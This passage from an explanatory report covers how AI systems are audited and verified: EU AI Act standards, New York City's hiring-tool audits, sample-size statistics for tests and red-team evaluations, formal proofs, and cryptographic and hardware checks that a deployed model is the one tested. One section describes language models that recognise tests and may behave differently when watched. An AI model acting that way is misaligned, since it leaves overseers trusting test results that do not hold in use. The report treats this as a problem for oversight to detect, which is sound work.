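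The case shows that a team can fill in most of the list for a real product. It is weak evidence that the product works, because Buscemi and colleagues report no detection rates or false alarm rates. Many entries describe work still to do, such as writing a datasheet. Buscemi and colleagues classify the system as high-risk, but EU vehicle-approval law is in the part of Annex I to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Act's requirements are supposed to reach such products later, through each sector's own laws. In July 2026 the legislators moved machinery into the same part.

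### What the standards certify

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks whether the organisation has policies, assigned roles, a way of handling risks and a routine for improving all of these. Because the certificate covers the organisation rather than its models, two certified companies could sell models of very different quality. Buscemi and colleagues add that the standard has no procedures for verifying compliance with the AI Act. Kroll's point that organisations with best-practice certificates still have data breaches applies here too.

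ISO/IEC 5338, also from 2023, deals more directly with stages than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It adapts older software and systems engineering standards to describe the processes in an AI system's life cycle, from first concept to retirement. Organisations use it mainly as a reference for arranging their work, so if they hold a certificate, it is more likely to be for 42001. Following 5338 is evidence that a team had a process for each stage, but it gives little information about the decisions the team made.

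The European harmonised standards will have more legal force. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The first AI Act standard to reach public consultation was prEN 18286, on quality management. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that the draft turns Article 17 into controls that an organisation can carry out and audit. According to VDE, a German technology association, the draft makes top management responsible for the compliance strategy. A standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is also being prepared. In July 2026, the Data Protection Report still described the postponement as giving the committee time to publish the AI Act standards.

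The delay affects makers of biometric systems more than it affects the bank or the city. These makers can assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission may issue instead. If neither exists by December 2027, all of them will need a notified body. The bank and the city would still assess themselves, but with less guidance. The first standard will mostly add detail to the duties on process, which were already the most detailed.

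### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 came first and is much narrower. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) puts the penalty for a first violation at $500.

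The audit is a behavioural check based on a single measure, the impact ratio. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women, the rates are 30 and 24 per cent and the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so no result counts as a failure. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks suitable people, so a tool that chose at random would score close to 1, the maximum.

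*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two auditors could therefore make different choices and publish different ratios for the same employer without either making a mistake.

Few employers published the required audit reports or notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices from 13.

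These figures don't show that the rest broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, and those that decide it doesn't don't have to publish anything. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance.

The agency that enforces New York City's Local Law 144 reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Their December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits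 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists inconsistent handling of complaints and little proactive enforcement among the findings, and reports that the agency agreed to most of the recommendations. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because applicants who never received a notice have no reason to suspect that software rejected them.

The city has a similar problem with its own systems. A state audit in September 2026 found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that doesn't show how many went unreported.

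The AI Act handles exemptions somewhat better than New York does. A provider can also decide that its Annex III system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk. But it must document that assessment before release, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to authorities on request. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration entry but kept the duty to register. European officials can therefore start from a list of systems whose providers claimed an exemption, which New York's inspectors never had. Whether they use the list will depend on their staff and budgets, and New York's experience suggests they may not.

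## Testing whether a system behaves as specified

An official who picks a system from such a list can ask the provider for its test report. Even if the report shows no failures in 1,000 trials, the system may still fail in use. The result supports a claim that the failure rate is below a certain figure, for inputs like those in the test, at a stated level of confidence. If the report leaves out the figure, the kind of inputs or the confidence level, the official can't tell what the provider has shown.

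### How many trials a clean result needs

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws *n* of those inputs at random. Each trial passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, they all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants a bad system to have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean result, so she sets

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

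The top of this fraction is about −3. For small *p* the bottom is very close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Showing that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The confidence level means that this test would wrongly pass at most 5 per cent of systems with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of having a failure rate below that, because that chance also depends on how likely this was before the test.

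A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 47,400 trials. If she plans 30,000, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 47,400, she gives the system two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. A forum should therefore ask when the team fixed the number of trials, which a dated specification would show.

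*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to safety tests, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model. AdvBench, a common test set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the result shows only that its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57 per cent on prompts of that kind.

Kaur also calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should change an estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose an official thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. By Kaur's formula, 520 harmless answers lower the probability of the worse rate from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 44 per cent. Kaur examined eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders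 of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The trials have to be independent. If a team writes 300 questions and rewords each one 100 times, it has 30,000 prompts, but the model may treat all the versions of a question alike. In the worst case, the team has only 300 independent trials, and finding no failures rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000.

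Testing also requires a way to decide whether each output is right, which engineers call a test oracle. *Quality Assurance Challenges for Machine Learning Software Applications* (Al Alamin and Uddin, 2021), a literature review that sorts 31 problems by life-cycle stage, lists the difficulty of designing an oracle under testing. For chatbots, the oracle is often another language model. If that model detects only half of the failures, 30,000 trials with no detected failures support an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate.

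The test inputs also have to resemble those the system receives in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that teams often already have test cases, but that these don't follow the distribution of real operating conditions. A team that knows how often each kind of input occurs can weight its results to match, but weighting can't make up for kinds of input that the test left out.

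*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities that came out of a conference with more than 100 participants, notes that research benchmarks for general-purpose AI fail to capture the complexities of the real world. It adds that evaluations of a system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment.

### The city's test results

The city's benefits model made mistakes in its test, so the zero-failure rule doesn't apply. The city needs to know how far the measured error rate could be from the true one. For a rate *p* measured on *n* claims, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

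The model wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of 1,900 correct claims. The margin of error is 0.8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2.7 to 4.4 per cent. The tester recorded a pass because 3.6 is below the limit of 4, but her sample doesn't show that the true rate is below 4. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses a stricter rule, under which the measured rate has to be below the limit by more than the margin of error. To pass under that rule, the city would have needed a measured rate below about 3.2 per cent, or the same 3.6 per cent rate on a sample of about 7,500 correct claims.

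The result for the two language groups is much less certain. The uncertainties of both groups add up, so with *n* correct claims in each group and a true rate of about 4 per cent, estimating the gap to within 1 percentage point requires

1.96 × √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / *n*) = 0.01, which gives *n* ≈ 2,950.

The city measured a gap of 1.8 points from 1,520 correct claims in the main language and 380 in others, so the margin of error is about 2.4 points. The true gap could be zero or four times the limit.

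Withholding the model was still the right decision, because the city had required a gap of at most 1 point and had no good evidence that the model met that requirement. Getting such evidence would have meant finding 2,950 correct claims in each group. To find that many, the city's investigators would have to check about 6,200 claims, which would take them more than six years. Even then, the city could be confident that the true gap was below 1 point only if the measured gap was close to zero.

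A specification is faulty if it includes a requirement that nobody can afford to test. The policy officer could have asked the statistical question during analysis and then chosen between a larger budget and a looser limit. About 330 correct claims per group are enough to estimate the gap to within 3 points. The specification should also forbid the team from retraining the model and retesting it on the same 2,000 claims until it passes, since a version may pass by luck.

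### Claims that nobody investigates

After release, the city learns the truth only about the 1,000 claims the model flags each year. Suppose the investigators find that 760 of these claims were correct and 240 were incorrect. The table shows two situations that would produce this result.

| | 1,000 incorrect claims in total | 2,000 incorrect claims in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect claims that the model flagged | 240 | 240 |
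| Incorrect claims that it missed | 760 | 1,760 |
| Share of incorrect claims found | 24% | 12% |
| Correct claims in total | 19,000 | 18,000 |
| Share of correct claims wrongly flagged | 4.0% | 4.2% |

If there are 2,000 incorrect claims, the share the model finds is half as large, and the model breaks the city's limit. The investigators' files would look the same in both cases.

A random sample of the unflagged claims can show whether the total number of incorrect claims is closer to 1,000 or 2,000. In a sample of 500, the city should expect about 20 incorrect claims if the total is 1,000 and about 46 if it is 2,000, a difference too large to put down to chance. The city should mix these claims with the flagged ones and not tell investigators which are which, because they may look harder at a claim they know the computer flagged.

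The check takes half a year of investigators' time, and most of the 500 people will have made a correct claim, so the city should make these checks as light as it can and report them separately. Using old investigation files would avoid the need for new checks, but the files have the same weakness here as they had as training data. The model's error rate on them could be higher or lower than on ordinary claims.

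### Failures of an unknown kind

Unlike the city, the developer of an AI agent that might delete a database or leak a password often doesn't know which mistakes to count. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that the next session will produce a kind of failure that has not yet appeared.

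The idea comes from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, which can estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If a developer has run 2,000 sessions and seen 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 12 in 2,000, or 0.6 per cent.

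Developers tend to check this figure repeatedly and stop testing when it seems low enough, which makes an ordinary confidence limit unreliable. Li and colleagues derive an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. On records of real sessions with coding agents, their limit was tighter than a standard one corrected for repeated checks. The basic method requires test inputs drawn independently from the same distribution as real use, but Li and colleagues extend it to other ways of choosing tasks and to imperfect automatic judges.

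The result depends heavily on what counts as a new kind of failure. A developer who puts every data leak in one category will soon stop seeing new kinds of failure, even if each leak happens by a different route. Li and colleagues suggest a better definition, which counts a failure as new if no existing fix would prevent it. A forum should ask for the definition along with the figure. The figure also measures only frequency, so a new kind of failure with a probability of 0.1 per cent could be a typing error or the loss of a hospital's records.

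### Formal proof and ordinary software

In formal verification, engineers state a program and a property in mathematical language, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof that the program has the property. A proof can cover every possible input, which no number of trials can do. For example, a proof can show that a hospital's cap on drug doses holds whatever dose the learned model suggests.

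Until recently, proving that code does exactly what its specification requires was too expensive for most software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. seL4 has such a proof, but experts spent years on the specification.

AI has made such proofs take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests' entry points, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details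 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

The guarantee covers compiled programs that run as a single thread, within a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. It doesn't rule out other bugs, such as a wrong answer that causes no crash. RISC-V is also less common than x86, the processor family used in most servers. Eight days later, the security company Zellic published a proof for a whole x86 program running on Linux. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes this proof to be the first of its kind.

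Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, point out that a proof checker can't check whether the mathematical model matches the real program or whether the specification describes the right behaviour. In one of their examples, an AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system defined *x* as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version was vacuously true and a checker would accept a proof of it.

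Anthropic's project avoided much of this risk by working on the compiled code rather than an AI's description of it, and by taking its specifications from existing tests. It also helped that programmers agree on what a crash is.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

People can't define "a photograph of a bus" the way they can define a crash, so researchers usually prove something narrower about neural networks. They take one photograph that the network labels correctly and ask whether the label would stay the same if every pixel changed by a small amount, such as 1/255 of its range. Even then, there are far too many altered photographs to test one by one.

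A verifier works with ranges instead. For example, if one unit of the network calculates 2*x* − 3*y*, with *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.2, the result must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. The verifier passes such ranges through the network, layer by layer, until it has a range for each label's final score. If the lowest possible score for "bus" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no alteration within the limits can change the answer.

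The ranges tend to become too wide because the method ignores some connections between units. The best tools then split the set of photographs into smaller sets and try again. They also search for a counterexample, which is an altered photograph that gets a different label.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

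The 94 per cent figure applies to the competition's problems, not to everything engineers would like to prove about a network. Almost a third of those problems involved sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Only 18 involved the largest network, which had 138 million. Leading language models are transformers, a type of network that is hard to verify. The competition's main transformer benchmark used two image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each, which labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

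Some of the properties are closer to what a regulator would want. One set of networks uses five numbers about the situation to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and the verifiers checked ten properties of this advice. Another set concerns controllers that have to stay safe in every state within fixed bounds, with each state described by two to six numbers. Proof seems most useful for such systems, which have few inputs and a requirement that engineers can write as a formula.

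Even when researchers train networks to be easy to verify, many cases remain unproved. One such network labelled 83.5 per cent of small test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, the winning verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the network's correct label. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

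A tool's claim that a property holds is also harder to check than Claude's proofs about software. When a tool in the competition reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on it. When a tool reports that a property holds, it doesn't have to supply a proof that others can check, although Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal. The lack of a proof matters because verifiers have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

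In the city's case, a verifier might prove that a small change in the amount claimed would never cause the model to flag a particular claim. Whether the model flags at most 4 per cent of correct claims depends on which claims people make, so the verifier couldn't prove that, and the city still needs its random sample to check it.

### Systems that recognise a test

Test results can be misleading when a system behaves differently in use. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that could recognise an official emissions test from signs such as how the driver moved the steering wheel. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Researchers discovered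 the high emissions by measuring the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads.

Language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. System cards that AI developers published in 2026 report signs of this, such as a model writing in its reasoning that a situation looks artificial. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model behaves better because of it, and a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. But such signs make test results weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, so a developer who has seen them should report them alongside the results.

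Larger samples don't solve this problem. Kaur argues that if a model behaves in a single way whenever it detects a test, there is a limit to what any number of prompts can reveal. The 30,000 clean trials would then support a claim only about how the model behaves when it detects a test.

Testers can make their tests harder for the system to recognise, for instance by replaying real user requests. They can also keep checking random samples after release, as the city does. If the failure rate in use is well above the rate in the test, the developer has to find out whether the inputs have changed or the system behaves differently when tested.

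The people who wrote Volkswagen's software knew what it was for, so a forum could look for whoever had ordered it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone wanting it to. A forum can still hold the developer to account for whether it looked for such behaviour and what it did about any signs it found.

### What different kinds of access allow

How much an auditor can establish depends on the access the developer gives her. With query access, the most limited kind, she sends inputs and receives outputs. She may also get the model's weights (its parameters), or the developer's documents and the chance to question its staff.

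| Access | What an auditor can establish | What she still can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Which failures she can provoke, and how often the system fails on her own inputs | How often it fails in use, if she doesn't know what real inputs look like |
| Weights | Weaknesses that a guided search can find, proofs for small networks, and perhaps internal signs that the model recognises tests | Why the team chose its requirements, and what staff do with the outputs |
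| Documents and staff | What the requirements were, which inputs occur in use, which tests the team ran, and who accepted the results | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |

One reproducible failure, found through query access, is enough to prove that a system can fail. Query access provides much weaker evidence that a system won't fail, though a skilled auditor can get more evidence from it than a fixed list of prompts would. In Kaur's example, a testing campaign would break a dangerous model nine times in ten and a safe model one time in ten. If one such campaign doesn't break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous rather than safe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. These rates are illustrative, and an auditor has to show that her campaign distinguishes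 safe models from dangerous ones. If it breaks nearly every model, the percentage of successful attacks does little to distinguish them.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards a mistake, and then repeat the step. In the verifier competition, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses the weights this way, found 1,007 counterexamples, while SobolBox, which sees only a network's inputs and outputs, found 355. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the method helps, and it exaggerates the difference because SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks and SobolBox in only 11.

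Companies have reasons to withhold a model's weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. *The Singapore Consensus* calls for secure facilities where outsiders could examine a model thoroughly without being able to steal it. Under the EU's AI Act, the notified bodies that assess systems get the weights only as a last resort. Leaving the weights until last makes sense for the city's model, where the main uncertainties are the error rates and the choice of requirements. It makes less sense for a large model that may recognise tests, because queries are then the least reliable source of evidence.

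An auditor can reliably learn some of the most basic facts only from documents and staff. If she had only the weights of the city's model, she could run it on any claim she invented, but she wouldn't know that the limit was 4 per cent, that real claimants often leave out papers, or that the tester had only 380 correct claims in other languages. Without the real claims, she couldn't estimate how often the model wrongly flags people.

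Documents alone are no better. Volkswagen's cars had valid test certificates, and most of the checks Buscemi and colleagues derived from the AI Act concern procedures and paperwork. For a system like the city's, an auditor probably learns the most by combining the documents with query access, so that she can run the model on her own random sample of real claims. She would still have to confirm that the model she queried is the one the city uses.

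## Confirming that the system in use is the one examined

Suppose the city gives that auditor its source code, a copy of the model and a connection through which she can send claims. She still can't tell whether the system she examined is the one that scores real claims, because the city could have given her one version and installed another, by mistake or on purpose. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited code that the social network X had published, describe this as a general limit of such releases, because outsiders can't confirm that the disclosed code is the code that runs.

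Comparing a few answers won't always show whether the system in use is the one examined. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the ordinary arithmetic of language models gives slightly different results depending on the software, the order of additions and the number of requests the machine handles at once. These differences can change a word, which then changes every word after it, so two runs of the same model can disagree. A cheaper model may also give the same answer as the examined one to an easy question.

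### What counts as the system

For an identity check, the system is everything the operator controls that can change an output. A bank's chatbot has at least six such parts, and a change in any of them can mean the chatbot no longer matches the tested version.

| Part | Example of a change | What customers get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The supplier stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 | A cheaper and slightly worse model |
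| Code | An update cuts off long messages | Answers that ignore the end of a question |
| Configuration | An engineer raises the setting for randomness | Less consistent answers |
| System prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) | Someone adds "recommend our own loans first" | Biased advice from the same model |
| Filters | The bank switches off its check for tax advice | Answers that the tester never saw |
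| Connected services | The chatbot reads interest rates from a different database | Wrong figures in good sentences |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists seven changes that save a supplier money and that customers are unlikely to notice. The supplier can use a smaller model, store its numbers less precisely, skip some of its layers, drop the earlier part of a conversation, or change the hidden prompt or the amount of reasoning. It can also let a small model draft text that the main model never checks, or reuse a stored answer from an earlier request.

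The bank will want some parts to change, such as the interest rates. Its specification should therefore list which parts must stay fixed and which may vary, or nobody can tell whether a difference is a breach.

### What X's published code leaves out

In 2023, X published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' timelines, and it updated that code heavily in 2025. The code is about 615,000 lines long, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the part that assembles the timeline. They traced each signal to whatever produces it, stopping where this led outside the released code. They also checked which components the current pipeline reaches and sorted those into four classes.

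| Class | What the release contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales a reputation score from 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | How far X marks down posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A call to an outside service or closed model | Labels such as "spam" from Grok, X's language model |
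| IV. Opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" content |

They found that the code on the live path depends on 13 models, services, lists and settings that the release omits. One is the model that scores every post. Another is the set of 30 weights that determine how much a predicted like, reply or complaint counts. All 30 are zero in the published code, which would give every post a base score of zero, so X almost certainly uses other values.

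The release also contains pipelines from 2023 that the current one never reaches. They refer to 36 settings that the release no longer defines, and without the reachability check Bekavac and Mayer would have counted these as further dead ends. In 2023 the code also boosted accounts with a blue check mark, which anyone can buy, multiplying their scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. By 2025 X had removed these boosts or left them in code that no longer runs, so an auditor who didn't check which code runs could have falsely accused X of still applying them. The check mark is still an input to the ranking model, but outsiders can't see its effect.

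"Live" here means only live according to the release. X's owner, Elon Musk, said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository has had only two substantive updates since it opened. In January 2026 X published a rewritten version in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse, partly because X's help pages still referred to the old one. An outsider can't tell from the files whether either version produces today's timelines.

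The audit is still useful because it turns a general demand for openness into 13 specific requests. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from large platforms. The Act neither mentions nor excludes source code.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Checking whether two files match is easy. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same string. The city's tester can include the model file's hash in her report. An official can later hash the file on the city's server and compare the two strings, which takes minutes even for a very large model.

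The comparison works only if the official hashed the file the server actually uses. A dishonest administrator could show her the tested file and load a different one. A mismatch also doesn't show whether a change is important, since correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the code's hash as completely as replacing the program would.

If the city wants to keep its model secret, it can publish a commitment. It hashes the file together with a long random number and publishes the result before using the model. The city can't later pass off another file as the original, because it couldn't find one that produces the same hash. Outsiders can't work out the file's contents from the hash. Without the random number, they could test guesses, for example by hashing both 4 and 5 per cent to see which limit the city had committed to. A commitment takes very little computation and relies only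 on the hash function. It proves that the city had settled on a particular file by the date of publication, but the city could still run a different one.

A digital signature links a statement to whoever made it. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one, which anybody can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. Signing takes very little computation, but the check assumes that nobody has stolen the secret key. A supplier could sign a receipt for every answer, naming the model that produced it. Song dismisses such receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. That is a good objection to using them as proof of which model ran, but they are more useful for accountability. If a former employee later shows that another model was running, the supplier has already signed a false statement and can't deny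 having made it.

### A lottery that applicants can check

Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), use these tools to show what they call procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker fixed the rule in advance, applied the same rule to everyone, and reached each result by following it. One of their examples is the lottery for United States diversity visas, where no one can tell from the winners' names alone whether the draw was fair.

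Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places. A checkable draw could go like this:

1. Before applications open, the operator publishes a commitment to the program and another to a secret random number, the seed.
2. When applications close, the operator publishes a commitment to the numbered list of applicants.
3. Somebody independent then produces a second random number in public, for instance by rolling dice. The program combines it with the seed and calculates a draw number for each applicant. The 50 lowest numbers win.
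4. The operator gives each applicant a proof that her result followed from the committed program, seed and list.

The first step prevents the operator from trying new seeds until a friend wins. But an operator who knows the seed could still work out which places on the list will win and put the friend in one of them. The dice prevent that, provided that the operator can't influence them.

The proof in the last step is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a reader verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information it depends on. An applicant learns that the operator followed the rule in handling her application, but she doesn't see the program or anyone else's application.

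To construct such a proof, the operator writes every step of the computation as an equation and combines the equations into polynomials. If any step is false, two polynomials that should be equal will differ. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so comparing them at one point chosen at random from at least 10^30 possibilities will almost certainly expose the difference. The operator adds random numbers to hide the values used in the computation.

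A lottery can be unfair even if every proof is valid. The committed program might give applicants from one country two chances each, or the list might include 200 people who don't exist. The proofs show that the operator followed the rule, but validation is needed to judge whether the rule is fair. The commitment also helps with validation, because a court that orders the operator to hand over the program can check that it is the one used in the draw.

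The city could do the same with its benefits model by committing to it before the year's claims arrive. Each claimant could then verify that the committed model scored her claim. But no proof would reveal that the input "papers missing" disadvantages people who can't read the form.

### Proofs for large language models

Until recently these proofs were far too slow for large models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds for a language model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method, which checks only a sample of paths through the network, creates a proof in milliseconds but offers a weaker guarantee.

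Three systems from November 2026 go further. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a supplier commit to a model and then prove that its responses came from that model. Solberg built Sable for open models, and Song built FlashProve-Next for closed ones. The table combines figures from Solberg and Song, who measured overheads against different baselines, so the overheads are only roughly comparable.

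| | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 32 billion parameters | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times | About 103 times |
| Designed to hide the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic | Whole numbers | Whole numbers | The supplier's usual arithmetic |
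| What the proof checks | The whole reply | One token by default | Random samples of the work |

Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to produce a proof for a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), which costs 6.4 cents. A bank could afford that for a disputed conversation, but probably not for every customer conversation. Each proof also reveals a little about the computation, so about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights.

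Sable and FlashProve prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so the supplier has to serve that version. In Sable, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model ranked the same next token first as the original did at 86.3 per cent of positions. On a standard test of knowledge, the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals.

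FlashProve-Next avoids this by allowing for normal rounding errors, but at its default settings a supplier could also skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating is cruder, since a supplier that sends a request to a cheaper model does all of the work wrongly. Lowering the tolerance from a half to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof.

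The supplier can also commit to every reply and prove only a random 1 per cent of them, as Song suggests. If it cheated on 100 replies, the chance of at least one being sampled is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. For 1,000 replies, the chance is over 99.99 per cent. Sampling is therefore likely to catch repeated cheating but can easily miss a single bad reply.

All these proofs depend on sound cryptography and correct software. FlashProve verifies the design of its protocol with a proof checker, but only tests the programs that carry it out. A proof also links a reply to a commitment, not to a test report, so the tester has to record the commitment of the model she examined. The proof covers only part of a chatbot. FlashProve-Next includes the hidden prompt, but it leaves out separate filter models and can't show that a connected database returned correct information. Establishing how the developer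 trained the model requires other evidence.

### Attestation by hardware

Trusted hardware can connect a running system to a tested one with far fewer resources. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that many modern processors and some AI chips support remote attestation, which can give a customer evidence that nobody has tampered with the code on the chip.

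The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the supplier starts a server, the chip hashes the software as it loads and shields the software's memory from the administrator. The customer sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, so the supplier can't reuse an old reply. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hashes with those in the test report. A dishonest administrator can no longer choose which file to hash.

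Song rejects attestation partly because it slows the chip. On Nvidia's H100, it reduced the number of tokens per second by 2.9 per cent with 64 requests at once and by 15.4 per cent with a single request, according to figures Song takes from *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Song's other reasons are that the customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from side effects such as timing, and that the protocol doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

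For most regulators it is probably still the better choice. A chip maker has no stake in how a city ranks benefit claims, so trusting the chip maker requires assuming much less than trusting the city's own word. The argument is weaker when one company makes both the chip and the model. The supplier also has the machine in its building, so it has more opportunity than any outsider to attack the chip physically.

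The hashes cover only what the chip measured. If the bank loads its system prompt after the server has started, or runs its filter on another machine, the chatbot can differ from the one the tester saw even when the signed report is correct. The bank has to include each fixed part in the measurement.

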